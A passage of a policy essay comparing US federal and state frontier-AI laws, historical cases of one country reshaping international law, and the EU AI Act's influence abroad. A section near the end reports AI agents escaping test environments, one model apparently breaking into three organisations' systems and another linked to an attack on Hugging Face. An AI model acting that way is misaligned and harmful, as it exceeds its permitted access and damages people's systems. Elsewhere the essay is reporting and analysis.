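EPIC's director, Alan Butler, wants Congress to match the strongest protections in state law. If the federal law were strong enough, states would have less reason to go beyond it, and ordinary conflict preemption could deal with any direct contradictions. Bullock would also leave room for the states, because they have found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws. A federal ceiling set in 2026 might therefore stay in place long after more capable models made stricter rules necessary. Fiefia criticised a three-year freeze by saying that "Three years is a lifetime in AI", and section 9(b) would last indefinitely.

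However, not all supporters of state action want states to handle catastrophic risk. Fiefia would leave it to the federal government because the danger crosses state lines, and would leave children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states. Bullock thinks only the federal government could run a serious audit system. Under Illinois's law, companies choose and pay their own auditors, so auditors may compete by being lenient. The state has neither the explicit power to write detailed rules for auditors nor the staff to do it well. These are good arguments for a federal law, but a law that set minimum standards and let states go further would address them as well as one that barred stricter state rules.

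### After the midterms

Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote of the full House in December. Democrats, Trahan's party, then won control of the next House. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January, it will have to start again in a House where Democrats decide which bills reach the floor.

Anthropic has also tried to shape a federal law. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, outside evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only after proving an imminent catastrophic risk to a court. Under the FRONTIER Act,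 the Secretary of Commerce could issue the order first and defend it in court afterwards. Anthropic's bill would also have overridden some state laws. The company said this wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

Later that month, Senate Republican leader John Thune was close to proposing a bill on advanced AI with Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, but disagreements with Anthropic put the bill on hold, according to a Punchbowl report relayed by Newsquawk (2026).

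A floor is more likely to pass the new House than the old one, but it would also need the support of the Senate and the president. Trump's order calls for a national law that forbids conflicting state laws, which a floor would not do. Because House Democrats can block a ceiling and Trump can veto a floor, a bill probably needs a compromise between the two. Meanwhile, New York's law and the first parts of Illinois's take effect on 1 January.

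## When one country departs from a treaty or an international practice

Congress can settle a disagreement with California by passing a statute, but countries have no legislature above them. When a country departs from a treaty or an accepted practice, the result depends on how other governments respond. They may copy the new rule or not object to it. They may negotiate because the rule affects their own ships or airlines, or because the first country keeps pressing them to adopt it. They may also complain and do little else, which is roughly what has happened with legal cannabis.

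### The seabed claim of 1945

Until the middle of the twentieth century, a coastal country controlled a narrow strip of sea, often three miles wide, and the high seas beyond it were open to everyone. On 28 September 1945 President Harry Truman issued *US Presidential Proclamation No. 2667* (1945), which claimed the oil and minerals of the US *continental shelf*, the shallow ledge of seabed that extends from the coast. Truman said that the world needed new sources of petroleum and that experts had advised that the shelf contained some. He left the water above the shelf open to other countries' ships and offered to settle overlapping claims with neighbouring countries on fair principles.

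No treaty gave the United States this right. Mexico made a similar claim within weeks, and Argentina, Chile, Peru and several rulers in the Persian Gulf followed before the end of the decade. In 1950 a committee of international lawyers in London concluded unanimously that these claims had already created a legal right for every coastal country. According to a report by the American Branch of the International Law Association (1950), the committee knew of no government that had protested against the examples it cited.

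The committee was describing *customary international law*, which binds countries without a treaty. A custom needs a *general practice*, meaning that enough countries behave in the same way, including those the rule affects most. It also needs *acceptance as law*, meaning that governments act as they do because they believe the law requires or allows it. Heads of state routinely congratulate each other on national holidays, but this is not customary law because nobody thinks they are legally obliged to do it.

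In practice, lawyers treat a country's departure from a rule as a proposal to change it, because the first country to depart can hardly meet this definition by pointing to a general practice. *Unfriendly Unilateralism* (Hakimi, 2014) describes lawmaking as a continuous process in which governments respond to each other's claims. The old rule weakens if governments repeatedly let violations pass, but strong and widespread condemnation can strengthen it. Silence counts as acceptance only if a government knew about the claim and had a reason to object. A country that objects from the start and keeps objecting can usually stay outside the new custom.

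Some lawyers thought the London committee had moved too fast. In 1951 Lord Asquith, the arbitrator in an oil dispute in Abu Dhabi, found the shelf doctrine still too unsettled to be law. Governments put the doctrine into the Convention on the Continental Shelf in April 1958, and the treaty took effect in June 1964, according to the Rule of Law Education Centre, an Australian charity.

The International Court of Justice's *North Sea Continental Shelf Cases* (1969) show how the two requirements work. Denmark and the Netherlands wanted to divide the North Sea shelf by the treaty's default method, a line equally distant from each country's coast. West Germany had not ratified the treaty, and the method would have given it a small share because its coast curves inward. The judges held that a country's basic right to its shelf was custom and so applied to everyone. The method of dividing the shelf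 was not custom, because there was some practice to support it but no proof that countries accepted it as law. Denmark and the Netherlands cited some fifteen boundaries that followed the method, but more than half of the countries concerned were parties to the treaty or soon became parties, and nothing showed that the others had felt legally obliged to use it.

The same judges called Truman's proclamation the starting point of the law on the subject. Countries would probably have claimed the seabed anyway as drilling technology improved, and Britain and Venezuela had already divided the seabed between Trinidad and the South American coast in 1942. But the later claims followed the form of the proclamation.

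The United States could not stop other countries from claiming more than it had. Chile and Peru soon claimed the water as well as the seabed, out to 200 miles, and Washington protested. Iceland extended its fishing zone in stages from 1958, and its patrol boats harassed British trawlers that ignored the new limits. In 1974 the International Court of Justice ruled that Britain could still fish beyond 12 miles from Iceland's coast. Iceland claimed 200 miles the next year. Many newly independent countries wanted such zones too, and in 1982 the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gave every coastal country an *exclusive economic zone* of up to 200 miles. Hakimi thinks Britain could have preserved the old rule only through an intense global campaign, which would probably have failed.

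### Canada's Arctic pollution law

In 1969 an American tanker, the *Manhattan*, sailed through the Northwest Passage to test it as a route for Alaskan oil. Canada's government responded in April 1970 with a bill to regulate all shipping within 100 nautical miles of its Arctic coast. At that distance, a foreign ship was normally subject only to the laws of the country whose flag it flew. The US government replied that it did not recognise "any exercise of a coastal state's jurisdiction over our vessels on the high seas", according to a press report from Toronto, *Canada Moves to Stop Arctic Pollution*.

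Canada was not confident that a court would side with it. O'Brien and Chapelli recount in *The Law of the Sea in the "Canadian" Arctic* that, while the bill was before Parliament, the government changed the terms on which it accepted the International Court of Justice's authority so that no country could sue it there over the new law. Parliament approved the bill in June 1970. Soon afterwards, the legal scholar Sutton noted that the government had still not brought the act into force, which gave Canadian diplomats time to seek support before Canada applied it to a foreign ship.

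They raised the issue at UN conferences on the environment in 1972, on ship pollution in 1973, and on the law of the sea from 1974. A clause on icy waters entered the draft of the Law of the Sea Convention in 1975. A year later, negotiators amended it to let coastal countries enforce their own rules in those waters, and it became Article 234 of the final treaty in 1982. The article lets coastal countries set "non-discriminatory" pollution rules for ships in ice-covered areas throughout the exclusive economic zone, which extends twice as far as Canada's original claim. The Arctic Governance Project's *UNCLOS Article 234* links the article directly to Canada's act.

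The United States had objected mainly because it feared that if Canada could regulate shipping 100 miles out, countries beside busy straits might do the same. Article 234 gave Canada the power it wanted, but only covered places with severe weather and ice for most of the year, so the naval powers kept their passage through warmer waters. The article also suited the Soviet Union, which had the longest Arctic coast.

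Countries still disagree about the article's scope. Unlike most special rules for coastal waters, laws under Article 234 don't need approval from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping. In 2010 Canada relied on the article when it required ships in the Arctic to report to its coastguard, and the United States argued that Canada should have gone to the IMO first. As the Arctic warms, some of these waters may also stop meeting the article's condition that ice cover them for most of the year.

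### Double hulls for oil tankers

Truman's claim and Canada's law asserted rights that some other coastal countries also wanted. The US rule on double hulls, by contrast, imposed a cost on American and foreign shipowners alike. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. It required new tankers visiting US ports to have a second hull inside the first, and it set a timetable for excluding older ships.

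In November 1990 the United States proposed a similar double-hull requirement for tankers to the International Maritime Organization. Governments added one to MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, in March 1992, and it took effect in July 1993. The National Research Council's *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998) traces the amendment to the US proposal.

The pressure came from access to US ports. The United States was the world's largest oil importer, and a tanker cannot change its hull between voyages, so owners who wanted to carry oil there had to build the whole ship to the American standard. By contrast, companies can use a barge to clean a ship's exhaust in California and nowhere else. Other governments also had to consider where old single-hulled tankers would go once US ports closed to them.

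The treaty rule was somewhat looser than the American one:

| | US act of 1990 | Treaty amendment of 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| New large tankers | Double hull only | Double hull, a mid-deck design with double sides, or an approved equivalent |
| Applies to new orders from | July 1990 | July 1993 |
| Largest single-hulled ships | Excluded at 28 years old in 1995, falling to 23 by 2000 | Extra protection at 25 years, double hull or equivalent at 30 |

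In 2000, a large, 24-year-old single-hulled tanker could not enter most US ports, though the treaty still allowed it to trade. Its owner could unload it at certain offshore sites until 2015.

The head of the US delegation said his government fully supported the amendment's principles because they were the same as those of its own act, according to MarineLink's *Double Hull Update*. But the United States did not accept the amendment's details, which were looser than the act's. In December 1992 it declared that the new rules would not bind it without its express approval, a US Government notice records. It made a similar declaration in 2002, MarineLink reported, after governments tightened the treaty again.

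That declaration was necessary because MARPOL uses *tacit acceptance*, under which a technical amendment takes effect on a set date unless enough countries object. Governments don't each have to ratify the amendment, which is a large part of why this treaty changed within two years of the US act.

They acted before there was evidence that the rule worked. The National Research Council found no spill of more than a million gallons in US waters from 1991 to 1995, the longest gap since records began in 1973. But it couldn't attribute this to the double-hull requirement, because old ships had only just begun to leave service. Its engineers estimated that a full change to double hulls would prevent four in five spills from collisions and groundings.

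### The EU's charge on flights

The EU tried to use access to its airports similarly, but with less success. A 2008 law brought aviation into the EU's carbon market from January 2012. Any airline flying into or out of the EU would need a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide emitted during the whole flight, including the part outside the EU. Most of the permits were free at first. US airlines challenged the law, but the EU's top court upheld it in December 2011.

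Other governments were much harder to persuade. China forbade its airlines to take part without permission, and the US Congress authorised the transport secretary to do the same. European manufacturers worried about losing aircraft orders in China. In November 2012 the European Commission proposed suspending the charge for flights to and from the rest of the world to give the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, time to agree on a global scheme.

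In October 2016, ICAO's members adopted a scheme that requires airlines to offset growth in emissions above a baseline by paying for cuts elsewhere. If international flights emitted 100 million tonnes in the baseline year and 110 million now, airlines would have to offset 10 million tonnes. Under the original EU law, they would have needed permits for every tonne it covered. Countries' participation is also voluntary until 2027.

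The EU probably sped up the global scheme. Governments had asked ICAO to deal with aviation emissions in 1997, but it agreed to design a worldwide measure only in 2013, while the EU's suspension was in effect. But opponents of the EU's charge wanted a global agreement mainly to get rid of that charge, and had little reason to accept strict terms. Industries make a similar calculation when they ask Congress to override a state law. The EU has kept its charge on flights within Europe, and when it revised the law in 2023, it left open the possibility of charging for flights leaving Europe starting in 2027.

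The US hull rule applied to ships in American ports, while the EU charged for fuel burned over other countries. *Jurisdiction Unbound* (Krisch, 2022) shows that governments often use a port visit to regulate what a ship did elsewhere, and that their claims are weaker without the visit. Australia, for example, tried to make all ships take a local pilot through the Torres Strait, off its north coast. After Singapore, the United States and others protested, it had to limit the rule to ships that called at Australian ports. The EU's charge did rest on visits to its airports, but the countries opposing it traded enough with Europe to threaten retaliation.

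### Foreign bribery

The United States banned its companies from bribing foreign officials in 1977. Investigations after the Watergate scandal had led more than 400 of them to admit to questionable payments worth over $300 million. Most other countries punished the bribery of their own officials but not of foreign ones. Some, including Germany, let companies deduct foreign bribes from their taxable income.

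American exporters complained that they were losing contracts to rivals who could still pay bribes. In 1988 Congress relaxed parts of the ban rather than repealing it, and asked the president to seek an agreement with the other members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries that included the main competitors. An earlier attempt to reach one at the UN had failed. The OECD's members agreed on a recommendation in 1994, and in December 1997 they and several other countries signed a convention to make foreign bribery a crime in each of them. It took effect in 1999.

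American lobbying only partly explains why other countries gave up an advantage they had benefited from. Corruption scandals in Italy, France and elsewhere had made voters less tolerant of bribery by the early 1990s. After the Cold War, Western governments also had less reason to keep friendly but corrupt regimes in power. The agreement's form helped too, since each government gave up the advantage at the same time as its rivals and members inspected each other's enforcement. Without the US law, though, no large exporting country would have had its own companies demanding such a treaty.

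The convention in turn changed American law. In 1998 Congress extended the ban to bribes for officials of international organisations and to foreigners who took any step towards a bribe on US soil. According to Krisch, the convention vindicated the broad American view of which cases a country may prosecute. US prosecutors later charged officials of FIFA, football's world governing body, partly because the money had passed through American banks. Most of the officials were from Latin America and the Caribbean, and no government seems to have protested. *Channeling Unilateralism* (2015), which uses bribery as one of its case studies, argues that prosecutions of this kind can make a treaty work better when some of its members won't enforce it.

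Companies' complaints about unfair competition can also weaken the original law. In February 2025 President Trump paused enforcement of the 1977 act, arguing that it put American companies at a disadvantage. The Justice Department resumed enforcement in June under guidelines that gave more weight to bribery that harms American competitors.

### Cannabis and the UN drug treaties

The drug treaties are a harder case because several countries now openly allow non-medical cannabis, which the treaties forbid, yet the texts have hardly changed. In December 2013, Uruguay became the first country to legalise cannabis for adults, a year after Colorado and Washington voted to do so. Canada followed in October 2018.

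These governments gave different legal explanations. Uruguay argued that the treaties exist to protect health, and that its duties under human rights law came first. Canada's foreign minister, Chrystia Freeland, told a Senate committee in 2018 that legalisation would breach some of the country's treaty obligations and that Canada had to be honest about it.

The United States had long been the treaties' strictest defender. In October 2014 William Brownfield, who led the State Department's narcotics bureau, said that governments should respect the treaties but interpret them flexibly, and should tolerate countries that legalised whole categories of drugs. He said he could hardly object to such experiments abroad when two of the fifty states were trying them. His explanation is unusually direct evidence that state laws changed the country's foreign policy.

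The International Narcotics Control Board, which monitors the treaties, rejected this reading. It accepts that a country may stop punishing people for possessing small amounts, as Marks notes. But it objected to Uruguay's legal market as soon as the law passed, and to Canada's when the shops opened. It has also said that a federal government cannot excuse a breach by pointing to powers that its constitution gives the states. The board can ask a government for explanations and can recommend that other countries stop trading medical drugs with it. It has not recommended this against Uruguay, Canada or the United States.

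The main formal change came in December 2020, when the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs voted 27 to 25, with one abstention, to remove cannabis from Schedule IV of the 1961 treaty, which lists especially dangerous drugs with little medical value. The World Health Organization had recommended this because of evidence that cannabis has medical uses. Cannabis stayed on Schedule I, which carries the main controls, so the treaty still limits its use to medical and scientific purposes. Legalisation in North America may have made some governments more willing to vote yes, but it was not the reason for the recommendation. In March 2025 the commission also agreed to set up an independent panel to review the whole drug control system, though the United States voted against it.

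The new practice is also far from becoming custom. Only a handful of the treaties' more than 180 parties have legal adult-use markets. Canada's example gives less support for a new custom because its government admitted a breach instead of claiming that the law allowed its conduct. The American position in 2014 was legally more promising because, under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, later practice can change how lawyers read a treaty if it establishes that the parties agree on the new reading. But the parties don't agree, as the board, Russia and others have kept objecting.

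Bolivia lawfully exempted itself from the 1961 treaty's ban on chewing coca leaf by withdrawing and then rejoining in 2013 with an exception for the practice. Objections from a third of the parties would have blocked its return, but only 15 objected. Canada didn't try this for cannabis. Legal scholars have suggested that countries with legal cannabis markets could sign a separate agreement to change the rules among themselves, but none has done so.

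The treaties still influence what some governments do. Germany planned to license cannabis shops, but European and international law were obstacles, and its law, in force since April 2024, allows only home growing and non-profit clubs. Marks treats the German law as a model for other countries because it stays closer to what the treaties permit. He adds that the treaties could make state cannabis markets in the United States more vulnerable in court, because judges may be more willing to set aside a state law that interferes with foreign relations.

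The drug treaties have probably stayed the same because governments are under little pressure to change them. Canada can run its cannabis shops without any other country's cooperation, so it has little reason to spend years negotiating. Other governments lose little by tolerating the shops, as long as the drug stays in Canada. Opponents of legalisation can keep the treaties unchanged even while its supporters ignore them. By contrast, tanker owners had to satisfy both the American rule and the international one, which gave governments a reason to align the two.

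### Catalyst or rule by the powerful?

Lawyers disagree about whether countries should act alone in this way. Daniel Bodansky, a scholar of environmental law, argues that critics often compare unilateral action with the wrong alternative, because if no treaty is in prospect, the choice is between one country acting and nobody acting. He and Gregory Shaffer have described unilateral action as one step in a longer series of actions and reactions, a view that Hakimi shares. Coleman (2014) made a similar point about climate change, writing that no treaty specifying what each country should do existed or was likely. The Paris Agreement followed a year later, but it lets each country choose its own target.

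Hakimi goes further and defends some acts that break the law. In 1995 an international fisheries body gave Canada 60 per cent of a halibut catch in the Northwest Atlantic and the EU 13 per cent. The EU used its right to object and claimed 69 per cent. Canada then seized a Spanish trawler on the high seas, which it had no legal right to do. Within six weeks the two sides had agreed on new shares and stricter inspections. Hakimi argues that when negotiation has failed, as it had before the seizure, doing nothing can harm the legal order more than a breach does.

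Hakimi's argument is easiest to accept when other countries endorse the result. Hakimi takes no position on whether any particular act was justified, and many of the same tactics can serve a worse cause. American trade threats in the 1980s helped produce the World Trade Organization's system for settling disputes, but other governments called the threats bullying at the time.

In *The Decay of Consent* (2014), Krisch studied competition law, climate change and terrorist financing, and found that formal treaties still mostly required consent but governments increasingly worked around them. His later article concludes that many countries have a valid legal claim to regulate global business, but only a few have the markets to make companies obey. Krisch objects that although these few countries' rules may solve shared problems, people in weaker countries live under them without a vote. He wants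 new ways to hold the rule-makers to account. According to a note in *Extraterritoriality's Empire*, Roger O'Keefe replied that national rules with a wide reach can serve interests that all countries share.

The cases partly support both views. A small country could not have started the hull rule or the bribery ban in the same way, because both depended on American economic power. But Iceland, with about 200,000 people, outlasted Britain in their fishing dispute because dozens of poorer coastal countries wanted the same rule. And the EU, one of the world's largest markets, had to back down over aviation. Economic power helped most when the other large economies were divided or had something to gain.

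### Conditions that recur

| Departure | International result | Years between them | Compared with the original rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| US seabed claim, 1945 | Treaty, 1958 | 13 | Much the same |
| Canada's Arctic law, 1970 | Article 234, 1982 | 12 | Wider zone, with more conditions |
| US bribery ban, 1977 | OECD convention, 1997 | 20 | Similar, though it leaves out bribes to political parties |
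| US double hulls, 1990 | Treaty amendment, 1992 | 2 | Looser |
| EU flight charge, 2008 | Global offset scheme, 2016 | 8 | Much weaker |
| Legal cannabis, from 2012 | No change to the ban on non-medical use | – | – |

A country's rule survived best when other governments could use it themselves. Every country with a coast gained from the seabed claim, and the few with icy coasts gained from Article 234. The flight charge only imposed costs on other governments, and it survived least well.

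Each successful country also kept negotiating after it had acted. Canada took its case to three conferences, and the United States brought a proposal to the IMO within months of passing its hull law. They had suitable forums, too. The bribery talks failed at the UN and succeeded in the smaller OECD, whose members included most of the competing exporters. The quickest change came through a treaty that countries could amend without ratifying each amendment. The drug treaties are much harder to amend, and no legalising country has campaigned for long to change their central rule.

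The last condition may be disappearing. Three of the five successful departures were American, and Hakimi and Cogan (2025) argue in *The End of the U.S.-Backed International Order* that international law as a whole has depended on American power and will change as the order built on that power changes. The EU is the obvious successor as a source of strict rules, but Bohnert (2025) contends in *Toxic Unilateralism* that its unilateral trade measures are polarising global trade relations. If so, other large economies may be quicker to retaliate than to negotiate, as China was over the flight charge.

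## Can one jurisdiction's AI rules change international rules?

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024 partly hoping that other countries would follow. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) quotes the EU governments' announcement that the law "can set a global standard". The Act applies to any company that sells AI in the EU, including American ones, so it is the best available test of whether one jurisdiction's AI rules can spread abroad.

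### What the EU requires of the most capable models

Much of the Act concerns particular uses of AI, such as hiring and policing. The part closest to California's SB 53 concerns *general-purpose models*, which can perform many tasks. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, signs that a model belongs in this group include training computation above 10^23 operations and the ability to generate language, images or video. Developers of these models must keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy.

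The Act imposes heavier duties for models that pose a *systemic risk*. It presumes such a risk above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the US state laws, and the Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate smaller models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of US and foreign rules by a Washington research institute, cites estimates from May 2026 of three models above 10^26 operations and about fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26. By those estimates, the EU threshold covered about six times as many models as the American one. The Commission is reviewing the EU threshold.

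Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. *Article 55* of the RGPD covers risks from a model's development as well as its sale and use.

The Act gives few details on how to do any of this. Independent experts set these out in a Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and a company that signs can show it complies with the Act by following the Code, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Companies that don't sign must show compliance another way.

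Under the Code's safety chapter, a company writes a safety framework and sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. If a model fails to meet them, the company must not release it (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, *Global AI Governance Overview*, 2026). This rule resembles the release ban that Governor Hochul had removed from New York's law. The Code also requires outside evaluation, unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the company can't find qualified evaluators.

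The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can order a company to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also make a company's offer to fix the problem legally binding, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million.

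### Have companies adopted the EU's rules elsewhere?

Two years before the EU AI Act became law, Siegmann and Anderljung predicted in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that parts of it would spread through both companies and other governments. In Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, Alex Engler expected a more limited effect. He thought some companies could separate their European operations from the rest, as Crum recounts.

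Most large Western developers have signed the Code. Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that the first 26 signatories included Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Anthropic is also on the Commission's list, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. No major Chinese developer is listed. Meta refused to sign, complaining of "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). Meta must still obey the Act.

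As with SB 53, the signatures are weak evidence that developers changed their behaviour, because many already had safety frameworks. CSIS cites a 2025 comparison by Oxford researchers that found that the Code largely matched the companies' existing frameworks.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) summarises two opposing arguments about whether the Code's requirements will spread further. One is that they will not, because under the AI Act a company can sell the same model everywhere and give the full safety documents only to Europeans. By contrast, companies rebuilt their data systems to comply with the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, and then had little reason to run weaker systems elsewhere. The opposing argument is that the requirements will spread, because the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself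 and making a different model for each market would cost too much.

Both arguments are probably right, but about different duties. If a company trains a model to refuse requests for help with weapons, customers everywhere get the safer model. But the Code also requires the company to send its unredacted safety framework to the EU's AI Office, which tells people in Brazil nothing. It also costs a company much less to use different filters on a model's answers in each country than to offer a different model in each.

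There is little direct evidence of spread so far. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found "only faint traces" of the Act in AI companies' privacy documents, and only Mistral, a French company, cited it. Developers still used the GDPR's terms. But a safety rule could change how a company tests its models without changing its privacy policy, so privacy policies are a poor test of the Code's influence.

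Some companies have kept AI products out of Europe. In 2024 Apple delayed its Apple Intelligence features there, citing EU competition rules for large digital platforms. That year Meta also withheld a Llama model that could interpret images, in a dispute mainly about privacy law. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025, so neither case shows how companies respond to them.

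### Few governments have copied the Act

Schwab and colleagues examined the laws and policies of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that have no frontier developer of their own. By 30 July 2026, these contained 136 provisions on evaluating AI or verifying claims about it. Only six were legally binding, and two of those, one from the EU and one from South Korea, applied to the company that built the model.

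South Korea passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect in January 2026. Officials called its safety duties for frontier models a world first (Jie, 2026, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*), although the EU's duties had applied since August 2025. The Korean law borrows the EU's language of "risk" and "transparency", as CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* explains, but it requires no outside audit and has much smaller fines. Its computing threshold is the same as the American one, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026).

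| | EU | South Korea | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold for safety duties | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Risks named | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, large-scale manipulation | Harm to infrastructure, public health, rights and financial stability | Weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes, loss of control |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | 30 million won (about €21,000) | $1 million per violation |
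| Enforcement | Since August 2026 | After a grace period of at least a year | Since January 2026 |

Brazil's Senate approved a bill modelled partly on the EU's AI Act in late 2024, after industry had weakened some of the bill's rules. It had not become law by the end of July 2026. Bills in Kenya, Nigeria and Chile would also require AI companies to assess risks, but none had passed by then. Norway is adopting the Act into its own law, though its close economic ties to the EU make it unusual. Switzerland, which also trades heavily with the EU, chose to amend its existing laws instead.

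CEPA, a Washington think tank, blames the Act's complexity and the high cost of complying before a product goes on sale. Many governments also see more benefit than risk in AI. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) reports that some critics doubt European rules suit poorer countries at all, because they have different needs and less capacity to enforce the rules. CEPA adds that a major AI accident could change this quickly, since politicians could use the Act as a ready-made text.

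### Delays in Brussels and a first case

The EU has delayed its own rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and policing, from August 2026 to December 2027 through the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026. The technical standards that companies needed were not ready, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) argues that the EU has only given itself more time.

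The delay does not affect the duties for general-purpose models. But Schwab and colleagues note that the Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity across the EU, so the detailed safety measures bind only the companies that sign the code. The delay may also weaken the Act's influence abroad. A company that expects further delays has less reason to redesign its products, and a foreign legislature has less reason to copy rules that the EU is revising.

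The first serious test of enforcement is approaching. In early December 2026, the European Commission was planning formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, though it might wait until January, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. OpenAI's case concerns the July attack on Hugging Face, which California did not treat as a reportable incident. Anthropic's case concerns Claude, which broke into three organisations' systems after a testing partner accidentally gave it access to the real internet, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*.

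The legal dispute is about where the attacks began, because the Act exempts some research before a product goes on sale and both companies were testing their models. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official told reporters that the EU would not apply its rules during testing but would apply them once a model escaped and affected the EU market. The companies could cite the exemption, and the Commission could cite Article 55's reference to risks from development.

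If the Commission wins, developers would have to consider EU law when they run dangerous tests in California, because they can't know in advance which country an escaped model will affect. That would be a much clearer example of the Brussels effect than any so far. The US could also retaliate, since President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target US companies.

### Did US and EU rules develop together?

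CSIS compared nine sets of frontier AI rules and proposals from the US states, the EU, an international summit and Anthropic. All nine require or recommend publishing a safety framework, assessing risks and taking steps to reduce them. CSIS doubts that the EU exported this approach and thinks the rules evolved together, which it calls *coevolution*.

The computing threshold is the clearest example of one jurisdiction's AI rules influencing another's. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, and most of the US state bills use the same number. EU negotiators were writing their own rules for general-purpose models at about the same time, and they used the order as a benchmark before settling on 10^25. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but three states' laws and South Korea's rules still use its number.

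Some of the same people also worked on AI rules in both California and the EU. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, campaigned for California's SB 1047 in 2024 and then chaired the group that wrote the EU Code's measures for reducing technical risks. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was a vice-chair of the Code's transparency group and a co-author of the report that California based SB 53 on. Many of the same advocacy groups, some with the same funders, took part in both places, as did OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

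SB 53 does not appear to copy the EU's rules, since it uses neither the EU's threshold nor its idea of systemic risk. Gomez and colleagues, cited by Schwab and colleagues, found that SB 53's two central terms, "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident", have no direct counterpart in the EU law. The timing doesn't suggest copying either. California's legislature passed SB 1047, with its safety plans and audits, almost a year before the EU published its Code, and the companies made their promises in Seoul even earlier.

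However, governments that share experts may still influence each other, because the experts can carry one government's ideas to another. The EU may also have made SB 53 easier to pass. By September 2025 the largest developers had already agreed to follow the Code, so they would have had trouble claiming that a weaker California law would ruin them. Crum's theory allows for this kind of influence. In his view, governments that are unsure how to regulate AI watch each other's experiments and copy selectively, and no single government sets the rules.

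Joint development explains the similarities between California's law and the EU's better than a Brussels effect does. The EU's influence is clearest in Norway and also visible in the general approach of Korea's law.

### What a US state can do abroad

Canada and the United States both changed treaties by acting first and then negotiating. An American state can also act first, but the Constitution bars it from making treaties, so it can influence other governments only by example, through companies, or by changing federal policy.

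In August 2025, while California was considering SB 53, OpenAI proposed that the state accept other governments' rules instead of writing its own. Its letter to Governor Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Lehane argued that federal experts could test models in ways a state could not, and that differing rules would help Chinese companies, which were "unlikely to abide by US state laws".

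Under that plan, EU rules would have replaced part of California's law for any company that chose them, without any action by Congress or the EU. Californians would also have depended on European officials to enforce those rules. A company might have avoided the state's rules just by signing an agreement with a federal agency, without accepting comparable ones. As enacted, SB 53 lets companies substitute only federal standards, and only for incident reporting.

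By July 2026 OpenAI was describing influence in the other direction, from US law to international rules. Lehane wrote that reverse federalism, once it had produced a national law, could lead to a "US-led global framework". He cited a discussion among the heads of AI companies at a G7 meeting and a proposal by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for an American-led forum in which countries and companies that followed the rules would get access to the technology.

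Congress has not yet passed that national law. California's laws could supply some of the rules for Altman's forum, but only the federal government could offer access, because it decides which AI exports to allow.

South Korea's threshold matches the one in California's SB 53, but it also matches the one in the 2023 order, so the match is not evidence that South Korea followed California. In *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, Eichen describes the Korean law as following in the footsteps of the EU's act and Colorado's. Colorado passed its law first, but that does not prove it influenced South Korea's.

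### Customers, developers and chips

The EU's power over AI companies comes mainly from its customers, so a developer can refuse the EU's terms if it is willing to give up those sales. Schwab and colleagues point out that governments without a frontier developer must regulate models built by companies they "cannot license or tax". The researcher Anton Leicht, whose view they discuss, thinks these governments should focus on how people use AI, because their attempts to constrain developers achieve little and may backfire.

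A government that hosts the developers can also inspect their offices, question their staff and regulate a model that nobody outside the company has used. It can even cut off users in other countries, as the US government did in June with its export-control order on Anthropic's models. The EU can order a company to withdraw a model from Europe, but it can't stop the company from selling it in India.

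California hosts several leading developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and can regulate them within the state, but it can't cut off users abroad in this way.

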